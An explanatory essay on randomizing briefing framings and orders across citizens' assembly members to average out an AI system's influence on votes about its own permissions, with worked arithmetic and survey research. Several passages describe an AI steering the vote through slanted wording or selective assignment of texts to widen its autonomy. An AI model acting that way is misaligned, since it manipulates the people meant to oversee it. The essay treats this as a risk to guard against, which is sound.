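# Randomizing framings and presentation order across participants to average out AI influence

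## What it means to randomize framings and orders

Randomizing framings means writing several versions of the same question, randomly assigning each person one version, and pooling all the answers. Pollsters do this with question wording and answer order, and some election offices do something similar when they rotate candidates' names through the positions on the ballot. Both do this because the way a question is presented can push people's answers in one direction, and a mixture of presentations should push them less than a single one that everyone sees. AI systems can now write the material that citizens read before they decide something, so people who work on AI have a reason to want the same method.

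Suppose a city uses an AI system to prepare decisions on housing benefit, and an official signs each one. The city picks 100 residents by lot for a citizens' assembly, which will study whether the system may approve claims without the official's signature and then vote Yes or No. Such assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, according to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026). The city promises to do what the members decide. The system also writes their briefing.

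Suppose first that all 100 members read the same text, text A. It calls the proposal "same-day approval", opens with how much sooner claimants would get their money, and mentions the missing signature in its last paragraph. Now suppose the system also writes text B from the same facts. Text B calls the proposal "approval without human review", opens with the missing signature, and ends with the faster payment. Fifty members, chosen at random, read text A and the other fifty read text B. The clerk then adds up all 100 votes.

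Many members would vote the same way whichever text they read, but the others can be swayed. If everybody reads text A, it pushes all of those others towards Yes. If members are divided between two texts, some are pushed towards Yes and others towards No, though not necessarily with equal strength.

### Why the briefing matters for AI alignment

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act on the right goals or values, which includes deciding whose values those are. One approach is to choose them through a procedure rather than by picking a moral theory. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that the main challenge is to find principles that people widely hold to be fair. The process for finding them should, among other things, give no party an arbitrary advantage. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes up his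 idea and looks for principles that come out of "a fair process of social deliberation" and that people actively endorse.

Developers then have to build the outcome of such a process into the AI system. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes two ways to do this. Developers can train the system on many individual human judgments, which leaves the norms implicit, or on an explicit list of principles in ordinary language. If the judgments or principles come from the public, someone has chosen the wording of the question the public answered. The paper also reports a broader objection from Schuster and Kilov, who argue that current proposals all rely on undemocratic procedures. A biased briefing would be a flaw even in a procedure they considered democratic.

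The difficulty is greatest when the AI that will follow the decision also helps people reach it. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) presents this loop as a benefit, with public deliberation governing the AI and better AI making the deliberation more effective. In the housing case, the loop can go wrong the first time through. If the system writes text A and the assembly votes Yes, the system ends up with wider permission than it would have got from text B. This can happen without anyone intending it, since the system might have picked up the phrase "same-day approval" from the housing department's press releases.

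Unlike ordinary human error, a shared briefing is a common cause that acts on every participant at once. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, note that the usual method of training on human choices assumes that those choices reflect one underlying standard "up to noise". Independent noise does little harm in a large group because one person misreads a sentence, another is tired, and their mistakes point in different directions. A shared text pushes everyone it influences in the same direction, so a thousand participants who all read text A will show the same tilt as a hundred. If anything, the larger group is more misleading, because its answer has a smaller margin of error.

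A leaflet by a human civil servant is also a common cause. The AI system differs because it has a stake in the result, since its own permissions depend on the vote, and because it can reach more people. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to extend deliberation far beyond the size of an assembly, since each added participant requires little more than some computing. For the same reason, one system's wording could reach everybody. They also want AI systems to inform formal decisions without making them. The housing system follows that rule because it only writes the briefing, but it can still sway the vote. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which conversations with AI changed voters' preferences.

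A chatbot still has this problem if it words its answer differently for each person, because every version comes from one model with one slant, and nobody knows what mixture of wordings the group received.

### Framing, order and being first

A framing is a particular wording, emphasis or selection of facts used to present a question whose substance stays the same. Pew Research Center's guide *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from a 2005 survey, in which 51% of respondents said the law should let doctors give dying patients "the means to end their lives". When the question described this as helping such patients "in committing suicide", 44% were in favor. Pew regards the two versions as asking about the same thing.

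It is not always clear whether two texts differ only in framing or also in substance. In January 2003 Pew Research Center found 68% in favor of military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, and 43% in favor "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties". Some readers will say that the longer question only selects a relevant fact, and others that it is a different question because it asks about a war with more casualties. No test settles this, so anyone who writes several versions of a briefing has to decide where wording stops and substance begins. For example, if text B mentioned the housing system's error rate and text A did not, the writer would have to decide whether they were still two framings of one proposal.

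An order effect is a change in people's answers caused by the order in which they see the options, arguments or sources. In *Nudge to nobesity II*, Dayan (2011) gave 240 students one of four versions of a pizzeria's menu, which listed the same dishes in a different order within each category. Students chose dishes more often when they were near the top or bottom of their category than when they were near the middle, by about 56 to 44. The split was about 55 to 45 in a second study with real customers in a Tel Aviv café.

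A primacy effect is an order effect in which the option shown first has an advantage. In *First Is Best*, Carney and Banaji (2012) showed people at a Boston train station two similar pieces of bubble gum, one after the other. Of those who had to choose within about a second, 62% took the first piece, compared with 51% of those asked to think about it. That is mildly encouraging for an assembly, whose members have days to think. But choosing between nearly identical pieces of gum is very different from settling a dispute about housing benefit, and most people have no existing view about gum that could compete with an early impression.

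Being listed first does not always help an option. Dayan's students took 50.5% of their choices from the top half of each category, so there was no primacy effect, and items benefited only from being near an edge. Pew Research Center reports that people who fill in a questionnaire themselves tend to favor options at the top of the list, while people on the telephone tend to favor the ones they hear last, a recency effect. A designer who assumes the wrong direction will correct for the wrong effect.

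The menu study also shows why the choice of orders matters. Reversing a list of ten items puts the first item last but leaves the middle items in the middle. Dayan could detect the penalty for middle positions only because some versions of the menu moved the middle items to the edges. Two orders are enough for a choice between Yes and No, which has no middle position, but an assembly ranking ten proposals would need more than a list and its reverse.

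Order can also affect the texts themselves. Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that summaries by language models (AI systems that produce text) depend on the order in which the model received its input. If the housing system builds its briefing from residents' letters, the letters it receives first may shape both text A and text B, and randomly assigning the finished texts would not remove that influence.

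### Three ways to present a question

The simplest design gives every participant the same presentation. Participants then argue about the same document, and a critic has only one text to check. The weakness is that any slant in the presentation can push everyone in the same direction, so it doesn't average out across the group.

Randomizing across participants means giving each person one framing or one order, chosen at random from a fixed set. That set is called the pool of framings, and the people who receive the same version form an arm. In the second version of the story, the assembly has a pool of two texts and two arms of fifty members each, and the pooled result is the vote of both arms combined. Rotation, which is often used for ballots, follows a fixed schedule instead of assigning versions at random, so that each option appears in each position equally often.

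Balancing within each participant means showing every member all the sides. Each of the 100 would read both text A and text B, or hear alternating speakers for Yes and No, so texts need not be assigned at random. One text must still come first, so a careful designer will also alternate or shuffle the order. This design takes more time. It also loses information, because someone who has read both texts can no longer show how she would have voted after reading only one.

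These designs are easy to combine. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) studied how people value AI-generated text by having 117 participants in the United States rate the output of four AI models on academic, professional and personal tasks. The study randomized frames across participants, assigning each person to choose a model under either a "personal-use" frame or a "beauty" frame. It balanced the models within participants by having everyone rate all four models on all three tasks, with the order of tasks and outputs shuffled.

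### What the lot is supposed to do

People who propose a lot can want quite different things from it, and a design that serves one purpose may do nothing for another.

Researchers most often randomize framings and orders to remove bias from the overall result. This can plausibly help, since a push towards Yes in one arm can offset a push towards No in the other. Pew Research Center, which randomizes many of its own lists, says only that randomizing "does not eliminate order effects" but spreads the bias randomly. The order still influences each respondent's answers, but no single option gets the favorable position every time.

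Random assignment does not protect each person from being swayed. A member who draws text A reads the same slanted briefing she would have read if everybody had received it. A member with text B may offset her vote in the count, but that does not make her own judgment any freer. Enríquez and colleagues ask that citizens be able to make choices "without manipulation or undue influence", and a city that sent out two lopsided texts would fail that standard for every member, even if the two slants cancelled out in the final count. Reading both texts is a more promising protection. So is conversation, since someone with text A will soon sit beside someone with text B. But once the two groups have compared notes, the difference between their votes no longer shows the effect of the texts alone.

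That difference matters for the remaining purpose, which is to make the AI's influence measurable. If all 100 members read text A, the city learns the total but cannot tell how much of it the wording produced. If members are assigned to two texts by lot, the groups differ only by chance, so a gap in the Yes vote larger than chance would explain must come from the texts. In *DELIBERATION.IO*, Pei, Enríquez and colleagues describe a pilot study on their online platform for public deliberation. They randomly assigned participants to see other people's comments in one of three orders: random, from most to least similar to the participant's own view, or the reverse. Those who began with similar views found the process more legitimate and felt better represented than those with a random order. These are feelings about the process, not votes on the issue, but they matter for alignment proposals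 that rely on people endorsing a procedure, because a platform's operator could raise endorsement by sorting the comments.

The gap between two arms measures only the difference between their texts' effects. If texts A and B both leave out the system's record of mistakes, the two arms might agree perfectly while both lean towards Yes. To detect a shared lean, the city needs a comparison from outside the pool, such as an arm with no briefing on the subject. *DeliberationBench* (2026), an experiment on how far conversations with AI change people's views, included such a comparison. Three quarters of the participants were in the treatment group, and the rest talked with the chatbot about travel. Half of the study's twelve topics concerned relations between people and chatbots, so chatting with one might itself have shifted opinions, and the travel group let the researchers allow for that. They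 also compared the changes with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss an issue before they answer.

Unlike some other remedies, randomizing framings and orders doesn't change anyone's answers or require a theory of what they really meant. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether those who train AI on human feedback should correct that feedback for quirks of human behavior, and they worry that someone could abuse this power "to intentionally remove inconvenient feedback". Randomizing still leaves a good deal of discretion to whoever writes the versions.

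How much a city should expect from assigning texts by lot depends on three things. The first is which influences offset each other in the pooled result, and what bias is left over. The second is which influences only become noise, meaning variation from one draw to the next with no steady direction. Because of noise, a close vote might have gone the other way if the same texts had gone to different people. The third is who chooses the pool of texts. In the housing case, the AI system wrote both texts.

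## The arithmetic of averaging over framings

A small model of the housing vote shows which influences cancel and which become noise. Its numbers are illustrative, not survey results, and real people do not divide as neatly as it assumes. Goldin and Reck (2018) built a more general version in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* and applied it to employees whose participation in a pension plan depended on whether enrollment was automatic.

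The model has two kinds of members. A consistent participant would give the same answer under every framing in the pool. A framing-sensitive participant's answer depends on which framing she receives, and in the simplest version she always votes the way her text leans. Call the consistent share of the assembly c, and call the share of consistent members who vote Yes q. The Yes vote is then

- cq + (1 − c) if everybody reads the pro-Yes text A,
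- cq if everybody reads the pro-No text B,
- cq + (1 − c)/2 if half the members read each.

Suppose the share of consistent members, c, is 0.8, and the share of those who vote Yes, q, is 0.45. Of 100 members, 80 are consistent, and they split 36 for Yes and 44 for No. The other 20 are framing-sensitive and vote Yes after reading text A and No after reading text B. If all 100 read text A, the proposal passes with 56%. If they all read text B, it gets 36%. If half of each group reads each text, ten of the sensitive members vote Yes and ten vote No, so the proposal gets 46% and fails, which matches the majority view among consistent members.

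The same result holds for other numbers. As long as the two texts are equally strong and each goes to half of the sensitive members, the pooled Yes share equals ½ + c(q − ½). The consistent members' distance from an even split is multiplied by c, so here 5 points below half become 4 points below half. The average therefore has the same majority as the consistent members, however few of them there are. A single text can reverse that majority. With q at 0.45, giving everyone text A produces a Yes majority once more than about 9% of members are sensitive to it.

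Whether the assembly as a whole wants what most of its consistent members want depends on how one interprets the answers of the other 20 people, which is the subject of the next section.

### Why a larger assembly does not help

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is a precise version of the idea that individual mistakes cancel out in a large group. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter independently has the same chance, above one half, of choosing correctly. As the group grows, the majority becomes more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. If each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right more than 99.9% of the time.

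The theorem relies heavily on votes being independent, and votes can be correlated even if voters never influence each other. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) gives the example of jurors who see more good in the defendant the sunnier the day is. One juror's "innocent" vote is then evidence of sunshine, and so evidence that the next juror will lean the same way, although the two have not spoken. Secret ballots and separate rooms don't remove this correlation. The shared briefing is a stronger common cause than the weather, because it concerns the question itself.

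The closest match to the housing vote is a model in which each voter follows an opinion leader with a fixed probability f and otherwise votes on her own judgment. Dietrich and Spiekermann report in *Jury Theorems* that the majority in a very large group is still sure to be right only if f is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is a voter's chance of being right on her own. When the leader is wrong, the only correct votes come from people who ignored the leader and judged correctly. Their share of the vote is (1 − f)p, which must exceed one half. If p is 0.55, f must be below about 9%.

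If text A takes the leader's place and we assume that No is the correct answer, the formula from the housing vote applies, with 20% of members following the text. Correct votes make up 0.8 × 0.55, or 44%, of the total, even in an assembly of a million. Assigning texts by lot splits the followers between two opposing texts, so half of them now vote No and the No share rises to 54%.

The jury theorems assume that a question has a correct answer. The housing question mixes facts, such as how often the system makes mistakes, with values, such as how long a claimant should have to wait for a human check. Cancellation doesn't require a correct answer, because the pooled formula depends only on vote counts.

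This kind of influence can greatly reduce the number of independent voters a group is worth, even when the correlation between votes is one most researchers would call negligible. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates the opinion-leader model into ordinary correlations. If the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, a 20% chance of following the leader produces a correlation of only 0.04 between any two votes, the square of 0.2. *Odds Law* (2026), a preprint on how groups of problem-solvers combine their answers, gives a formula for how many independent voters a correlated group is worth, judged by how widely its vote share varies. The number is n/(1 + (n − 1)γ), where n is the size of the group and γ the correlation. At a correlation of 0.04, a group of 100 is worth about 20 independent voters, and no group, however large, is worth more than 25.

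The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a more realistic theorem that allows for common causes. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their reliability levels off at roughly the chance that the shared circumstances point towards the truth. If one briefing in ten misleads most of its readers into voting wrongly, a city that uses a single briefing for each decision will get about one decision in ten wrong, however many people take part.

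Opposed texts can improve on this because they make some votes lean against each other. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) summarizes a 1992 result by Ladha that negative dependence across groups can make a majority more accurate even when some voters are poorly informed. The texts do have to be opposed, not just different. If the AI system wrote two texts and each was equally likely to lean towards Yes or No, independently of the other, both would lean the same way half the time.

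### What the lot turns into noise

If the city held the same vote many times, with a fresh draw of texts each time, bias would be the error in the average result, and variance would measure how much the results differed from each other. Giving everybody text A produces 56 Yes votes every time, so it has a large bias but no variance. Drawing lots removes the bias if the texts are equally strong, but introduces variance.

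If the clerk tosses a coin for each member, an average of ten sensitive members will vote Yes, with a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) of √(20 × ¼), or 2.2 votes. A Yes majority takes 51 votes, and 36 come from consistent members, so at least 15 of the 20 sensitive members would have to get text A. The chance of that is about 2%. If the clerk instead hands out exactly fifty copies of each text, the standard deviation falls to 2.0 votes and the chance of a Yes majority falls to about 1%.

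These chances are small only because the consistent members were not closely divided. Suppose they had split 41 to 39 against the proposal. If a coin toss chose each member's wording, No would win 59% of the time, Yes would win 25% of the time, and 16% of draws would end in a tie. The wording would no longer favor either side, but the result would often depend on the coin tosses.

More participants help here, unlike when everyone reads the same text. An assembly of 10,000 with the same proportions has 2,000 sensitive members, and the standard deviation is 22 votes, or 0.22 percentage points. The noise grows with the square root of the assembly's size, while the margin grows in proportion to it. Even the close split, now 4,100 to 3,900, would be very unlikely to flip, since Yes would need a draw about four and a half standard deviations from the average.

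That calculation assumes a separate coin toss for each assembly member. But members sit at tables and talk, so an organizer might prefer everyone at a table to have read the same thing. Researchers sometimes make the same choice. In the experiment in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), researchers first assigned individuals to prepare for a discussion in different ways, such as talking with an AI system, and then formed groups of three who had all prepared in the same way.

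If the city tosses one coin for each of ten tables, and each table has two sensitive members, those two always vote together, so the twenty sensitive votes depend on only ten tosses. The standard deviation rises to 3.2 votes, and the chance of a Yes majority rises to over 5%. The chance is higher still if the sensitive members all sit at four tables, five to a table, because Yes then wins whenever at least three of those tables draw text A.

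| How the city assigns the texts | Standard deviation of the Yes vote | Chance that Yes wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 members, one toss per member | 2.2 votes | 2.1% |
| 100 members, exactly fifty copies of each text | 2.0 votes | 1.1% |
| 100 members, one toss per table, two sensitive members at each of ten tables | 3.2 votes | 5.5% |
| 100 members, one toss per table, five sensitive members at each of four tables | 5.0 votes | 31% |
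| 10,000 members, one toss per member | 22 votes (0.22 points) | practically zero |

Giving text A to exactly five tables and text B to the other five would remove the noise completely if every table had two sensitive members. If those members all sat at four tables, this split would only lower the chance of a Yes majority from 31% to 26%. The organizer does not know who is sensitive, so she cannot tell which case applies.

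Assigning texts to individuals and seating them at mixed tables avoids the problem in theory, but the members will still talk. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyzes a large forecasting tournament in which teammates could see each other's forecasts. Two teammates were wrong together about 1.15 times as often as two people from different teams. Forecasters who had only been randomly assigned the same training shared no extra errors. Team membership may not have been random, so the higher rate among teammates might have other causes. Still, it suggests that discussion at a table can make members' votes correlated, whichever text each person read. The model can't show whether this would help or harm the assembly, because it assumes that sensitive members never change their minds after reading.

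No matter how steady the total becomes, each sensitive member still votes the way the text she was given leans. Random assignment determines 20 votes in the assembly of 100 and 2,000 in the assembly of 10,000.

### Four ways the average can still be wrong

The arithmetic so far assumes that the texts are equally strong and share no slant, that the random draw is fair, and that a simple majority decides. Dropping any one of these assumptions can change the outcome. The first three cases below produce residual bias, which is the tilt that remains in the pooled result after averaging.

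**Unequal strength.** Suppose 48% of members would vote Yes after an even-handed briefing. Text A raises this by 10 points and text B lowers it by 4. If half the members read each text, the average effect is +3 points, and the proposal passes with 51%. Unlike noise, this bias does not shrink as the assembly grows. In an assembly of 10,000, the proposal would pass almost every time, because its one-point margin over 50% is large compared with noise of about 0.2 points.

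If the city knew how strongly each text pushed, it could give text A to two sevenths of the members and text B to the rest, and the pushes would cancel. But it only sees the results of the two arms, 58% and 44%. That 14-point gap is equally consistent with pushes of +10 and −4, +7 and −7, or +14 and 0. An even split would leave a bias of 3 points in the first case, none in the second and 7 points in the third. To tell which case is true, the city needs some idea of what people would say without either text.

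Averaging over framings does not remove a slant that all versions share. In the original example, if both texts leave out the system's record of mistakes, six consistent members who would have voted No had they known about it vote Yes instead. Text A then gives 62%, text B gives 42%, and the pooled result is 52% instead of 46%, so the proposal passes. The gap between the arms is still 20 points.

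These six members are consistent by definition, because they would give the same answer under both texts. Goldin and Reck's method has the same limit. It assumes that people who choose the same thing under every frame are choosing what they prefer, and Goldin and Reck give an example where this fails. People choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, and researchers vary only which payment is the default. If impatience distorts everybody's choice under both defaults, the people who look consistent are making the same mistake both times.

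More texts would help only if the new ones lacked the slant. The city could ask several companies' AI systems to write them, but the systems' faults may overlap. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate probabilities for 568 already resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and all three models tended to overestimate the chance of Yes. Spiro then looked for signs that human forecasters had picked up the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared. He found no significant effect, though the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. These were forecasting errors by models that companies have since replaced, so they are indirect evidence about slanted briefings. They are still a reason not to count three companies'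 texts as three independent opinions.

Asking a panel of AI systems to look for slant has a similar weakness. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models committees whose members are each right 80% of the time and tend to err together. Using correlations measured between openly available models from different families, it finds that even an infinitely large committee would keep between 21% and 90% of a single member's error rate, which means it would be wrong between 4% and 18% of the time.

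The texts have to be assigned at random, because an even split alone does not prevent the AI system from steering the vote. Suppose the system decides who gets which text, and sends text A to all 20 sensitive members and 30 consistent ones, and text B to everybody else. Each text goes to exactly half of the assembly, but the proposal gets 36 + 20 votes and passes with 56%, the same result as if everyone had read text A. The system would not even need to identify all the sensitive members, since Yes would reach 51 votes if 15 of them received text A. If a fair coin decided who got which text, 15 or more of them would receive text A in only 2% of draws.

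The clerk could count the copies and compare the two groups' votes without detecting the scheme. About 67% of the 50 members with text A would vote Yes, against 45% of those with text B. That gap of 22 points is close to the gap of about 20 that an honest draw would produce.

Goldin and Reck call the missing condition frame exogeneity, meaning that the frame a person receives is unrelated to how she would choose under either frame. Random assignment guarantees this, but giving each frame to equal numbers of people does not. A system could violate the condition unintentionally by trying to send each reader the version she will find most convincing. The simplest protection is for a person to draw the assignments in public from a final list of members, without involving the AI system.

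**A threshold other than half.** Suppose the city requires 60% for a change this serious, and 62% of the consistent members are in favor. With c at 0.8, their Yes votes come to 49.6% of the assembly. Random assignment adds the votes of half the sensitive members, another 10%, so the proposal fails with 59.6%. To pass, it would need support from 62.5% of consistent members, or about 67% if only 60% of the assembly were consistent.

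The lot has no bias towards Yes or No in this case, but it pulls the total towards 50% because it makes the sensitive members split evenly whatever everyone else thinks. Goldin and Reck make this point about referendums in a footnote, and add that under a supermajority rule the best option may be to isolate the average choice of the consistent voters. Thresholds below half have the reverse problem. If a proposal needed 40% support to get on the ballot, one with 38% support among consistent members would qualify with 40.4% overall.

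### What the lot reveals

The gap between the two arms estimates how much the choice of text matters, but the estimate is rough in a small group. With true shares of 56% and 36%, its standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) is about 10 percentage points for two arms of 50 members and about 3 for two arms of 500.

An ordinary assembly can therefore detect only very large effects. The true gap of 20 points is about two standard errors in an assembly of 100, and researchers usually want an estimate to be at least that far from zero before they trust it. The estimated gap would fall short of that threshold in nearly half of such assemblies, and the city might conclude that the wording hardly mattered. A gap of 5 points is enough to decide many votes, but the city would need about 1,600 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

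If the city gives everyone at a table the same text, each arm provides less information. Suppose each table has ten members and the correlation between their votes is 0.1. By the formula in *Odds Law*, the ten are equivalent to about five independent voters. An arm of 50 is then equivalent to about 26 independent voters, and the standard error rises from about 10 points to more than 13.

With enough people, the two arms also give an estimate of how the consistent members voted, although nobody knows who they are. Goldin and Reck get this estimate by counting the people who chose against their frame. In the model, 44% of text A's readers vote No despite its push, and 36% of text B's readers vote Yes despite its push, so these people must be consistent. Random assignment makes each arm representative of the whole assembly, so 44% of all members are consistent No voters and 36% are consistent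 Yes voters. The Yes share among consistent members is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.44), or 45%, which is the value the model started with.

This estimate is also imprecise in a small group. If the members are a random sample of residents, its standard error is about 6 points with arms of 50 and 2 points with arms of 500. So an assembly of 100 could not reliably tell whether the city's consistent residents were for or against the proposal. It also could not easily use the estimate to rescue a proposal that had 62% support and needed 60%.

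The method also assumes that each text pushes everyone it influences in the same direction, but some people react against a push. A resident who finds "same-day approval" too much like an advertisement might vote No if she reads text A and Yes if she reads text B. Goldin and Reck call such people frame-defiers, and show that they pull the estimate towards one half, because the method counts half of them as consistent Yes voters and half as consistent No voters.

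Defiers also hide the influence of the wording. If 15 of the 20 sensitive members follow their text and five defy it, the arms come out at 51% and 41%, a gap of only 10 points, although the text still decides 20 votes. If ten follow and ten defy, both arms come out at 46%. The city would then see no sign that the wording mattered, even though the draw still decided the votes of one member in five.

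## Whether an average over framings measures what people want

In the housing vote, the pooled Yes share of 46% includes ten votes from the 20 framing-sensitive members, because the lot assigns half of them to each text. Whether 46% measures what the assembly wants depends on what those 20 people want. Some writers think such people lean both ways at once or have no settled wish. Others think such people have a wish that the texts hide, or that they don't care.

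### An answer as a sample of reasons

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected opinion researchers' earlier assumption that a survey question measures a view the respondent already holds. Americans interviewed twice, six months apart, gave the same answer only about half the time, and small changes to a questionnaire could change answers substantially. Zaller and Feldman explain this by proposing that most people have a mix of "considerations", or reasons for favoring one side or the other, and answer by averaging whichever ones come to mind. Which ones come to mind depends partly on chance, and recently raised ideas come more easily. One teacher they describe wanted more government spending in May because the schools were in crisis, but wanted cuts in June because government was too big.

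On this account, people have leanings, although no single answer reveals them. Zaller and Feldman imagine someone with 80% of her considerations on the liberal side of an issue. If she answers from one consideration at a time, she will often contradict herself, but in the long run she will give the liberal answer 80% of the time. A framing changes which considerations come to mind. Text A makes a member think of late payments, and text B makes her think of the missing signature. Averaging over both texts therefore seems a good way to estimate the member's leaning.

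The estimate is accurate only if the texts have small effects. Suppose each text doubles the weight of the considerations on its own side. A member whose considerations favor Yes by 80 to 20 would vote Yes 89% of the time after text A and 67% after text B, which averages 78%. If each text multiplied the weight by ten, the average would be 63%. Strong texts move the average toward an even split even when they are equally strong.

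The average can also mislead if it decides a vote. Suppose 40 members have 90% of their considerations on the Yes side, and the other 60 have 40%. If each member votes on a single consideration drawn at random, the expected result is 36 + 24 = 60 Yes votes, although 60 members lean No. Zaller and Feldman say that a poll shows "a balance of considerations" and does not count true attitudes. On that reading, 60% is a good poll result but a questionable reason to adopt a policy that most members lean against. The discrepancy shrinks if members call more considerations to mind before they vote, because each then comes closer to voting the way she leans. An assembly with days to think should therefore do better than a telephone poll. But Zaller and Feldman also expected people to answer more reliably after a prompt to stop and think, and their data did not confirm it.

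The evidence that people are ambivalent is fairly good. In a 1987 survey, Zaller and Feldman asked people what came to mind about job guarantees, public services and aid to Black Americans. On each issue, about 75% of those asked before they answered the survey question showed some inner conflict, though the prompts may have inflated that figure by asking about both sides. Among those asked only afterwards what they had been thinking, 36% to 48% did.

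Zaller and Feldman listed randomizing question order among the "patch-ups" that keep the problem from becoming conspicuous, but did not conclude that researchers should randomize. Zaller later granted that the model of opinion in his 1992 book overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape. The model in the previous section has the opposite fault, because it treats 80 members as immovable and the other 20 as entirely passive.

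### Attitudes without preferences

Bartels (2003), in *Is “Popular Rule” Possible?*, drew a harsher conclusion from similar evidence, that citizens have "attitudes but not preferences". In his view, they hold real values and beliefs, but these are not complete or coherent enough to produce one definite answer to a policy question. In a 1950 experiment he discusses, 36% of Americans would have let Communist reporters work in the United States, compared with 73% of those first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters.

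Bartels suspects that most observers would find 73% the more legitimate result, because it takes in a relevant point about fairness that the other group had overlooked. But a question that raised more relevant points might be better still, and no question can raise them all. In other examples, the wording changes the result without adding a relevant point. In the 1970s, 44% to 48% of Americans would "not allow" a communist to give a speech, but only about half as many would "forbid" it. Bartels sees no sensible way to say which result is the public's true opinion.

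The problem also affects binding votes. In 1997 Houston asked its voters whether to ban affirmative action in city contracting and hiring, and they said no by 55% to 45%. The city council had replaced an earlier wording about discrimination and "preferential treatment" with this question, which had the same legal effect. Most observers seem to have believed that the earlier wording would have passed.

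Bartels does not discuss averaging in the article, but his argument applies to it. If half the public hears each version of the question about reporters, the pooled result is 54.5% in favor. If two thirds hear the plain version, it is 48%. Choosing equal shares therefore needs the same justification that he finds missing for choosing a single wording. On this view, the 46% in the housing vote describes how residents responded to two particular texts handed out in equal numbers, and collecting more data would not make it a measure of what they want.

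Druckman (2013), in *Pathologies of Studying Public Opinion, Political Communication, and Democratic Responsiveness*, makes a related objection to the claim that unstable opinions are random errors that cancel out in a large group. He argues that adding opinions together often gives a biased picture of the public, and that news coverage and politicians' messages shape those opinions.

Voting still has a point. Bartels also set out his distinction in the essay "Democracy with Attitudes", and in The Monkey Cage's *Unequal Democracy Roundtable* (2010) he denied that it meant voters have no views. He also wrote that a government that responds equally to its citizens shows respect for their equal dignity, even if the resulting policies are not the best ones. That would give the city a reason to hold the vote and obey it whether or not it measures a preference. Assigning the wordings by lot would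 then serve fairness, because neither side would have its wording read by everyone.

Bartels's examples also contain a good deal of stability. If being asked about American reporters first could only make people more willing to admit Communist ones, then 36% would have said yes in either order and 27% would have said no in either order, so the order of the questions would not have changed the answers of 63% of the public.

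### Counting only the people who choose consistently

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, but this doesn't work when the choice depends on the framing. In 2009, Bernheim and Rangel proposed a cautious rule, summarized by Goldin and Reck, under which economists infer a preference only where a person's choices agree across framings. Under this rule, a member who would vote No after reading either text prefers No, but economists can't infer a preference if her vote would change with the text.

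In the housing case this gives 36 members who prefer Yes, 44 who prefer No and 20 blanks. Neither side has the 51 members needed for a majority of the whole assembly, so the rule does not show what most members want. The city also could not apply the rule directly, because each member reads only one text and nobody can observe what she would have done with the other. Giving everyone both texts would help, but Goldin and Reck cite evidence that the order in which people see two framings can affect their choices.

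Goldin and Reck's own method estimates the totals without identifying the individuals. Besides a fair lot, it needs the consistency principle (consistent members prefer what they choose), frame monotonicity (nobody reacts against a text) and frame separability (the framing does not change what a person prefers). If people choose hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer, the season is not a framing, because it changes what they want. After text B, 36% of members voted Yes, and after text A, 44% voted No. Under the four assumptions, these votes against the texts put support among consistent members at 45%, as in the previous section.

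The pooled vote gives 46%, and its one-point difference from 45% comes entirely from the 20 sensitive members. Both figures include the 36 consistent Yes votes, to which the pooled vote adds ten from the sensitive members. Using 45% as an estimate for the whole assembly assumes that the sensitive members divide like everyone else, which would add nine.

Bartels would be most likely to dispute the assumption of frame separability. In the reporters experiment, Goldin and Reck's formula gives 36/(36 + 27), or 57% in favor among consistent respondents. But this assumes that the earlier question was only a framing. If it reminded people of a principle they care about, it may have changed what they wanted, in which case the formula does not apply.

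### Why the sensitive members may want something else

Even if all four assumptions hold, the 45% describes only the consistent members. Goldin and Reck show that the share of the whole group that prefers Yes could then lie anywhere between the results of the two arms. Here it would be 36% if all 20 sensitive members really preferred No, and 56% if they all preferred Yes. Without frame monotonicity, the range here is 0% to 92%, and an option can lose under both texts even though most people prefer it.

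The estimate carries over to everyone only if sensitivity to the framing is unrelated to preference, and Goldin and Reck think this will often be false. One of their models treats sensitivity as a lasting trait that depends on things like education or experience, which may also affect what people want. In another, people think a choice through only when enough is at stake to justify the effort. Suppose the members who prefer Yes expect a modest gain from faster payments, while those who prefer No fear a wrongful refusal. The Yes supporters would then go along with the text more often. If 16 of the 20 sensitive members were mild Yes supporters, 52 of the 100 members would prefer the proposal, although the pooled vote rejects it.

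Goldin and Reck found this kind of link in their pension data. Employees whose enrollment depended on the default were more likely to prefer being enrolled than employees who chose the same way under either default, so counting only the consistent employees understated support for enrollment.

Data on AI training show a similar pattern. Developers train many AI systems on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked whether these ratings reflect genuine preferences. They reanalyzed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. People who scored similar requests inconsistently gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

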